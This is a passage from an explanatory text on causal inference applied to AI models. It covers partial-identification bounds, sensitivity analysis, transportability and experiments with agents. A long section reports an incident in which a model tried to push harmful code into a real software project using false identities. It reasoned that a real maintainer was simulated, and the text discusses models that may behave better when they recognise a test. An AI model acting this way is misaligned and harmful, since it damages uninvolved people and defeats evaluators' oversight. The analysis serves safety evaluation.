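highest E[Y(1)] = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82

If the agent never ran the tests, the unknown part would be the 60%:

lowest E[Y(0)] = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.20

highest E[Y(0)] = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.80

The effect of the tests is therefore at least 0.42 − 0.80 = −0.38 and at most 0.82 − 0.20 = 0.62.

Charles Manski, who also described the reflection problem, developed bounds of this kind around 1990. The bounds still assume consistency and no interference. For an outcome that is either success or failure, the interval is always exactly 1 wide and includes zero, so the data alone can never show whether a treatment helps. Data on more jobs would not narrow the interval, but an additional assumption can.

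| Added assumption | Effect of running the tests |
|---|---|
| None | −0.38 to 0.62 |
| Tests never turn a success into a failure | 0 to 0.62 |
| The agent tends to test the easier jobs | −0.38 to 0.20 |
| The agent tends to test the harder jobs | 0.20 to 0.62 |

The last row follows because the harder jobs, which the agent chose to test, would succeed no more often than the others under the same treatment. With tests, the jobs the agent left untested would succeed at least 70% of the time, so E[Y(1)] is between 0.70 and 0.82. Without tests, the jobs it did test would succeed at most 50% of the time, so E[Y(0)] is between 0.20 and 0.50. The effect is therefore at least as large as the raw difference of 0.20.

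Each assumption needs evidence other than the success rates. The second row would be wrong if the tests sometimes used up the time limit. To choose between the last two rows, the developer would have to find out how the agent decides which jobs to test.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

These bounds allow for any amount of confounding, however implausible. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst instead calculates how much confounding it would take to explain the result.

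The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, does this for a risk ratio RR, the success rate with the treatment divided by the rate without it. Suppose a hidden confounder is a times as common among treated units as among untreated ones, and multiplies the success rate by b. If the treatment has no effect, the largest risk ratio that this confounder can produce is

ab / (a + b − 1)

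The E-value is the strength E that would be just enough if a and b were equal. Setting a = b = E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and the solution is

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, this is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. A confounder with a weaker link to the treatment (a) needs a stronger link to the outcome (b). If a is 2.5, b has to be at least 6, and if a is 2 or less, no value of b is enough.

The coding agent's risk ratio is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, which has an E-value of 2.15. A confounder of that strength is easy to imagine. For example, all the jobs with tests might have had clear instructions, compared with 47% of the jobs without tests. If jobs succeed 70% of the time with clear instructions and 33% without them, and the tests have no effect, the success rates would still be 70% with tests and 50% without.

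Whether an E-value is reassuring depends on how strong confounders usually are in that setting. In the earlier example of a company with two models, B's raw success rate was 1.31 times A's, which has an E-value of 1.95. Easy tasks were four times as common among B's tasks as among A's, and up to 2.1 times as likely to succeed as hard ones. An analyst who had no record of difficulty and thought such a strong confounder was unlikely would have picked the wrong model. The E-value also doesn't address problems other than confounding, such as dissatisfied users leaving more ratings.

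Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, developed a similar method for linear regression. They measure a hidden confounder by the share of the remaining variation that it explains in the treatment (R²_D) and in the outcome (R²_Y), after the regression has accounted for everything else. The bias is then

|bias| = SE × √(df × R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D))

where SE is the estimate's standard error and df is roughly the number of observations minus the number of variables. Suppose a log gives an effect of 8 points with a standard error of 2 points and 1,600 degrees of freedom. A confounder that explained 9.5% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome would be enough to reduce the estimate to zero.

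The analyst can compare that figure with confounders already in the data. If the recorded difficulty of a request explains 3% of each, a hidden confounder would have to be about three times as strong to remove the effect. If difficulty explains 12%, a hidden confounder of similar strength could remove the effect, so the analyst should not rely on the estimated effect.

### Omitted variables and a model's test score

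*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) uses a more general version of this approach to predict how well a model will do on a new kind of text that hasn't yet been labelled with correct answers. The usual method starts from labelled text, gives more weight to examples that resemble the new text, and adds a correction based on the model's predicted errors, much like the doubly robust estimator for usage logs.

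This adjustment only covers differences that appear in the numerical representation of the text. It misses facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, and details that the representation loses. The paper allows for both by adding a margin to the estimated loss, a measure of how badly the model does:

worst-case loss = adjusted estimate + ρ C_Y C_D σ ν

The analyst can calculate σ and ν from the data. σ is the typical error in predicting the loss, and ν is larger when the weights are more uneven. The other three factors describe the omitted variables. C_Y measures how well they explain the loss, C_D measures how well they explain the weights, and ρ measures how closely these two contributions are related. For example, with an adjusted error rate of 20%, a σ of 0.4, a ν of 1.5 and an assumed ρ C_Y C_D of 0.2, the true error rate could be as high as 32%. To choose a plausible value for ρ C_Y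 C_D, the analyst can leave out some known features and see how much difference they make.

Lin and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems that the model had probably seen in training, and on two altered versions. One version changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the underlying logic. The ordinary adjustment was too optimistic for both, and more so for the problems with new logic. The worst-case estimate matched the true score once the omitted variables were assumed to be strong enough, and they had to be much stronger for the problems with new logic. But the researchers found the matching strengths using the true scores, so this doesn't show that an analyst could have chosen them in advance.

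They also trained small models to minimise the worst-case loss. On product reviews with artificial labels, where the researchers controlled which variables were omitted, the advantage over the ordinary adjustment grew with the strength of the omitted variables. On two real datasets, about emotion and hate speech, allowing for some omitted variables improved the results, but assuming very strong ones made them worse. The best value of ρ C_Y C_D was about 0.8 for emotion and 0.06 for hate speech, so no single value suits every problem.

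### Replacing the control group

The most direct test of an observational method is to try it on a question whose answer is already known from an experiment. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with an American job-training programme for people with very poor employment prospects. The programme had chosen participants at random, and among the men in LaLonde's data it raised 1978 earnings by $886.

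LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with people from two national surveys and tried to recover the experimental result with the statistical methods of the time. Imbens and Xu (2024) report in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that the estimates varied widely and were often large and negative. The groups were already very different in 1975, when men in the programme earned about $3,000 and men in the surveys earned about $14,000 in one and $19,000 in the other. Tests of how well each statistical model fitted the data did little to identify the ones that agreed with the experiment.

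In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more favourable conclusion. They used a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. They compared participants only with survey members who had a similar propensity score, which is a person's estimated probability of being in the programme given their recorded characteristics. Their estimates came close to the experimental one.

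Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data with about ten methods, after removing people who had no counterpart in the other group. With one survey, all the estimates were close to $1,911, the experimental result for the remaining men. With the other, all the estimates were negative and the experimental result was $306, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out agreement. Most estimates for LaLonde's original sample of men were also negative.

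The methods agreed once the groups overlapped, but they all adjusted for the same variables, so their agreement does not show that they were right. Similarly, five estimators that produce the same estimate from one usage log may all fail to adjust for the user's taste.

A placebo test could have given the analysts reason for doubt. The training took place after 1975, so it can't have affected earnings in that year. The estimated effect on 1975 earnings was close to zero in the experimental data, but it was large and negative with every method that used survey members as controls, even for the survey that had reproduced the experimental result for 1978. The placebo test is stricter than the main analysis because it can't adjust for 1975 earnings, so failing it doesn't prove that the 1978 estimate is biased. Imbens and Xu still think the close match for 1978 may have given researchers false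 confidence.

Before the trimming, the survey that got the average effect right still got the effects for different kinds of men wrong. It implied effects from −$5,667 to $7,102, whereas the experimental data implied −$236 to $3,817. A company that wanted to route each type of request to a different model would need an estimate for each type, not just the average.

### A prediction that worked

Researchers can check some observational claims about language models in the same way. The fine-tuning check on capability factors was one such test, and the gains were smaller than the estimates implied.

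*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a more successful case. The researchers had language models choose between two numbers, two first names or two fictional cities, with no right answer. Each domain had about 200 items, and each item appeared in two pairs. Presenting each pair in both orders with 50 wordings gave about 20,000 choices per domain. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the winner from features such as a number's size or a name's popularity.

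To test the regression, they built controlled pairs in which one feature differed and the others stayed as similar as possible. The correlation between predicted and actual win rates was 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. The average errors were only 5 and 8 percentage points, so the predicted win rates were also roughly the right size. The correlations alone could not show this, because a correlation can be high even if every prediction is twice as large as it should be.

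Raw win rates would have been a worse guide. Multiples of 10 won only 37–52% of their original comparisons, depending on the model. In the controlled pairs, being a multiple of 10 increased the win rate by 31% to 35% over a baseline of one half. One possible reason for the difference is that multiples of 10 are always even and never prime, while the models tended to prefer odd numbers and primes. Chance may also have contributed, since only about 44 of the 200 pairs compared a multiple of 10 with another number.

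This setting was unusually favourable for observational analysis. The researchers paired the items at random, so nobody's preferences influenced which options were compared. Asking every question in both orders balanced any tendency to pick the option presented first. The remaining confounding came from features that occur together in the same item, and the researchers could calculate most of these from the item itself. Names have associations that are harder to list, which may be why the predictions were less accurate for them. By contrast, usage logs come from people who chose the model and wrote the prompt for reasons the log usually doesn't record.

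### Cases where the estimate failed

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages show that an observational estimate can fail badly even when every variable is recorded. Their observational data suggested that more examples of a symbol could make a model worse at predicting it. Comparing very different languages might have explained this result, so they also kept the structure of one language fixed and varied only its probabilities.

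The observational and experimental results still differed at most of the eight states. When examples were scarce, the two error estimates differed by a factor of roughly ten or more at three states. At one state, more examples sharply reduced the experimental error estimate, while the observational estimate stayed flat or rose. At another, the two curves were almost parallel. An analyst who had measured the bias at one state therefore couldn't have used it to correct the estimates at the others.

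Many questions have no experiment to compare with. In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, Bynum and Cho (2024) create test data whose true effects are known. The researcher draws a causal graph, and a language model generates each variable's value from only the text of its direct causes. In a small example, GPT-2 generates whether a person trains at the gym or outdoors and whether their marathon time improves. The researcher can set the training to either option for the same person and record both outcomes.

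Adjusting for the weather made the estimated effect more accurate when the weather was a confounder in the graph, but not when it was a collider. Across thousands of larger datasets about breast cancer treatment, causal inference methods did better than other methods, but even advanced ones had trouble estimating effects on individuals.

These datasets help find estimators that fail even when the causal graph is known, but they can't show whether an analyst has drawn the right graph for a real log.

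## Carrying a conclusion over to deployed models

A correct estimate applies to the setting it came from. Suppose a company randomises whether its coding agent has to run a project's tests, and finds that running them raises the success rate by 20 percentage points on hard jobs and 4 on easy ones. Half the jobs in the trial were hard, so the average effect was 12 points. The company wants to predict the effect for a customer whose jobs are different.

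### Which differences matter

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the theory of transportability in the early 2010s to determine when a causal conclusion from one setting can be carried over to another. The analyst draws a causal graph and marks every variable that may be produced differently in the target setting, where the conclusion will be used. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that it is produced the same way in both settings.

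If only 10% of the customer's jobs are hard, the analyst can reweight the groups:

τ* = Σ_x τ(x) P*(x)

Here τ(x) is the effect in group x in the trial, and P*(x) is that group's share of the target. The customer can expect a gain of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 points. This calculation is valid if, once somebody has set the treatment and X is known, knowing which setting a job came from would not help predict its outcome. A difference between the settings that is unrelated to the outcome, such as the time of day when jobs arrive, needs no correction.

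Some differences between the trial and deployment affect a step between the treatment and the outcome. Suppose the customer's jobs are as hard as the trial's, but its tests are worse. Tests help only when they find a bug, in which case they raise the success rate by 40 points. They found a bug in 30% of the trial's jobs, which accounts for the 12-point effect, but they find one in only 10% of the customer's jobs. If finding a bug helps equally in both places, the effect for the customer is 0.1 × 40 = 4 points. The company can estimate the 10% by running the customer's tests on a sample of jobs, without waiting to see which jobs succeed.

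Reweighting fails if the customer's jobs use a programming language that never occurred in the trial, because the trial has no results for that language. It also fails if the customer's agent uses a different language model that responds differently to a failed test. The trial has no data on that response, so the company needs either outcomes from the customer's model or a reason to believe that the two models respond alike.

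### An incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, faced several of these problems at once in 2026. For a cybersecurity exercise in July, it deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards. During the exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project whose developers had nothing to do with the exercise, and used false identities to press for its approval. The developers refused, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

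*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments. An agent on a long task regularly replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the code, edited it to add up to 16 clarifications, and let the model continue with simulated tools. One clarification, for example, was that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, with 25 reruns for each. In separate copies, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

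With about four clarifications, most of Mythos 5's answers began to state that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task with 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

Facts about the maintainer had no detectable effect at this point in the run, although a result of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 11%. The explicit prohibition had a large effect, so the model's actions depended on the summary's contents.

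The original summary contained misleading words such as "persona" and "sim". The researchers removed these in every rerun, including those without clarifications. Mythos 5 still continued, so it did not need the words to do so. But because no rerun kept them, their contribution to the original run is unknown.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same run. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic replayed the run from different points and with different edits.

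| Replays of Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| From early points, unedited | Began the attack in 83% |
| From early points, with earlier reasoning edited to mention possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| From the middle or late attack, unedited | Stopped in 2% |
| From the middle or late attack, edited to show that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

So information about harm made a large difference before the attack began and very little afterwards, which agrees with AISI's result. Anthropic suggests that the attack gathers "momentum". But the early and late edits differed in content as well as timing. Inserting the same sentence at every point would be a better test of momentum.

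### A new version of the model

Replacing Mythos 5 with a later model changes the process that produces the outcome, so developers can't determine from data on Mythos 5 alone how its successor will behave. They have to test the successor, and the size of the change in behaviour may depend on the test.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a permitted target and off-limits outsiders. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes another set of simulations by Anthropic.

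| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated challenges: tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | 60% | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's replays from early points: began the attack | 83% | 0–13% (range for three newer models) |
| Anthropic's other simulations: took a severely harmful action | About 80% | About 30% |

The new version did better in every test, but the rate fell by a factor of about 200 in the first and less than 3 in the last. The tests count different actions, and nobody knows which test most resembles the situations the deployed model will encounter.

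Extrapolating from one version to the next would also have given wrong predictions. In AISI's challenges, the rate rose from 8% for the earlier Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 1% or less for the later Anthropic models. The 8% may be too low, since Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. Across OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

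Two models may show the same rate of a behaviour for different reasons. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver harmful code, but GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. If these stated reasons do explain the behaviour, GPT-5.5's zero rate is less likely to hold where there are fewer obstacles.

Anthropic acknowledges a further limitation of replaying the incident. To compare models, the investigators gave each newer model a history that another model had produced. On its own, the newer model might never have reached that point, or might have reached it with a different record of its own reasoning.

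### When a model takes the situation for a test

Newer models may also do better because they recognise tests more often. Let q be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ its rate of misconduct in those runs, and r₀ its rate in the others. Then

rate in tests = q r₁ + (1 − q) r₀

Suppose an old and a new model both misbehave in 60% of runs when they do not recognise the test, and never when they do. If the old model recognises the test in 2% of runs and the new one in 90%, their measured misbehaviour rates are about 59% and 6%. In deployment, where there is no test to recognise, both might misbehave 60% of the time.

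The real figures leave this possibility open. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the idea of an alignment test (a test of whether the model acts as intended) in only 2% of the simulated challenges, while the later Anthropic models raised it much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

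Comparing runs with and without stated suspicion would not establish whether suspicion changes behaviour, because suspicion was not randomly assigned. For example, a scenario that looks artificial may both raise suspicion and offer fewer opportunities for misconduct. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect measure of whether it recognised the test. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases, though the question itself may have prompted the idea. Researchers could instead randomly vary the details that give a test away and see whether behaviour changes. In the other incidents that Anthropic replayed, telling a model that its surroundings were real or simulated strongly affected whether it stopped.

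A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do something to a fictional person that it would not do to a real one. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32% is hard to interpret. AISI left the model out of its main analysis of the incident for this reason.

Still, a model can make the same judgement wrongly in real use, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model's reasoning mentioned being in a simulation 0.76% of the time during internal deployment. They therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

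### When there are few cases

Replays start from a situation that has already occurred. The overall rate of an incident is

P(incident) = P(situation) × P(incident | situation)

and replays estimate only the last factor. For the other, researchers need records of ordinary use, and the answer depends heavily on which records they count.

In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the 95% interval is about 11% to 35%. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes much larger searches of Anthropic's own records. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, about one per 47,000. It then searched more broadly, across about 481 million transcripts, and found four, about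 one per 120 million. Most of the added transcripts came from work in which the model may have had no opportunity to reach an outsider. None of these rates applies directly to customers' agents, which run with different tools and safeguards.

A result of zero is also uncertain. If an event never occurs in n independent runs, the upper end of a 95% interval for its rate is roughly 3/n. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver harmful code in 300 simulated runs, which gives an upper limit of about 1%. But AISI got those 300 runs by running each of 100 scenarios three times. If the three runs of a scenario always turned out alike, they would count as only 100 observations, and the limit would be about 3%. Even a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 incidents in a million comparable situations.

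### When others adapt

A small trial measures the effect of a change while almost everyone else behaves as before. Suppose a company instructs 1% of its purchasing agents to bargain harder, and each saves $10 per purchase. If it gives all of them the instruction, sellers may raise their opening prices by $10, and the saving will disappear. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents that adapt to one another face an environment that keeps changing.

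Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found an effect whose direction depends on the other player's behaviour. Four small open models played two-player games of ten rounds, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In some games, both players sent a non-binding message (cheap talk) before each round. The outcome measured was switching, the share of rounds in which a player changed its action from the previous round.

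In one experiment, the researchers kept the history fixed except for the partner's last action and compared two standard messages, one about mutual benefit and one about putting oneself first. For Google's Gemma, the selfish message raised expected switching by 11.9 points if the partner had just cooperated and lowered it by 24.3 points if the partner had not. On average, the selfish message therefore lowers switching by about 6 points with partners who cooperate half the time, but raises it by about 5 points with partners who cooperate 80% of the time. An analyst who knew the partners' behaviour in advance could reweight for this, but the messages may change that behaviour too.

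### From behaviour to mechanism

Different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Mythos 5 may have continued despite 16 clarifications because the computations that determined its actions did not use them, or because those computations used them but gave more weight to finishing the task. Both explanations predict 25 continued attacks out of 25. To distinguish them, researchers would have to examine or alter the network's internal state, then find out how any alteration affects the whole interaction.

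Lorè and colleagues show how much the effect of one step can differ from the effect of a whole interaction. Messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. They also replayed recorded games with the history fixed and compared the results with and without the partner's latest message.

| Model | Reduction in switching with messages throughout the game (points) | Reduction from the latest message alone (points) |
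|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 83.2 | 12.9 |
| Granite | 73.5 | −0.8 |
| Gemma | 14.5 | −0.4 |
| Falcon | 8.3 | 4.4 |

The last column uses the models' probabilities instead of their actual moves, so the columns are not exactly comparable. Even so, an analyst who tested only the latest message would have concluded that communication hardly affects Granite. The large effect of communication over a whole game probably comes from earlier messages, including Granite's own, and from the moves that followed them.

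The researchers then changed the internal state of Qwen and Falcon in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each layer of a network passes a long list of numbers, h, to the next. They found a direction d in these numbers that separated messages about mutual benefit from selfish ones, and removed it each time the model chose an action:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

They let play continue after each altered move, so the move became part of the history for later rounds. When they removed the component at layer 22 of 28, Qwen's switching rose from 6% to 70%. It kept alternating between the two actions, usually with high confidence in each move, rather than choosing close to randomly. Measuring the effect on a single move would have missed this pattern.

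The experiment shows that play over a whole game is sensitive to this component, but not that messages normally make play steadier by acting through it. Removing another component of the same size might have been just as disruptive, and the researchers did not try random removals in continuing games. The two kinds of message also recommended different moves, so the direction may represent the recommended move rather than concern for mutual benefit.

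### The cause of one attack and the motive behind it

In Anthropic's replays from early points, a mention of possible harm in the model's reasoning reduced the share of attacks from 83% to 13%. This is a claim about an average, and randomly assigned edits with enough reruns are sufficient evidence for it.

Whether that mention would have prevented the attack in July is a counterfactual question about one run, so reruns can give only a range of probabilities, as with the file-deleting agent. The range is narrow here because the mention has a large effect. Of the 83 attacks in every 100 replays, at most 13 would have gone ahead despite the mention, so the probability that it would have prevented the original attack is between 84% and 100%. For the late edit, the same reasoning gives only 3% to 5%. Both ranges ignore sampling error and assume that the replays behave like the original run, although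 a Claude model had to simulate the tools' responses.

Even if the probability is high, other factors may also have been necessary for the attack. The exercise's instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route, and the model had internet access, without which it could not have reached a real project. To check what the instructions contributed, investigators would have to rerun the exercise from the beginning with the mistake corrected.

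A claim about motives needs different evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it complete its task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, but no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. For instance, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of simulation, though many human developers keep such files in their projects. Mythos 5 also gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Anthropic uses the similar term "biased reasoning" in its account of the earlier incidents.

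These findings fit the hypothesis, but they also fit a simpler one. A model trained largely on simulated exercises might treat every situation as simulated, whether or not this helps with its task. Because the maintainer was human, most mistakes about him or her would involve inferring a simulation under either hypothesis. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about training is indirect and that a model's stated reasoning is hard to verify.

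Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the model a task it can complete only if a person is real, such as collecting an opinion from a member of the public, and then supplying a simulated person. A model that reasons towards finishing its task should now produce bad arguments that the person is real. A model with a general habit of assuming simulation should still say that the person is simulated.
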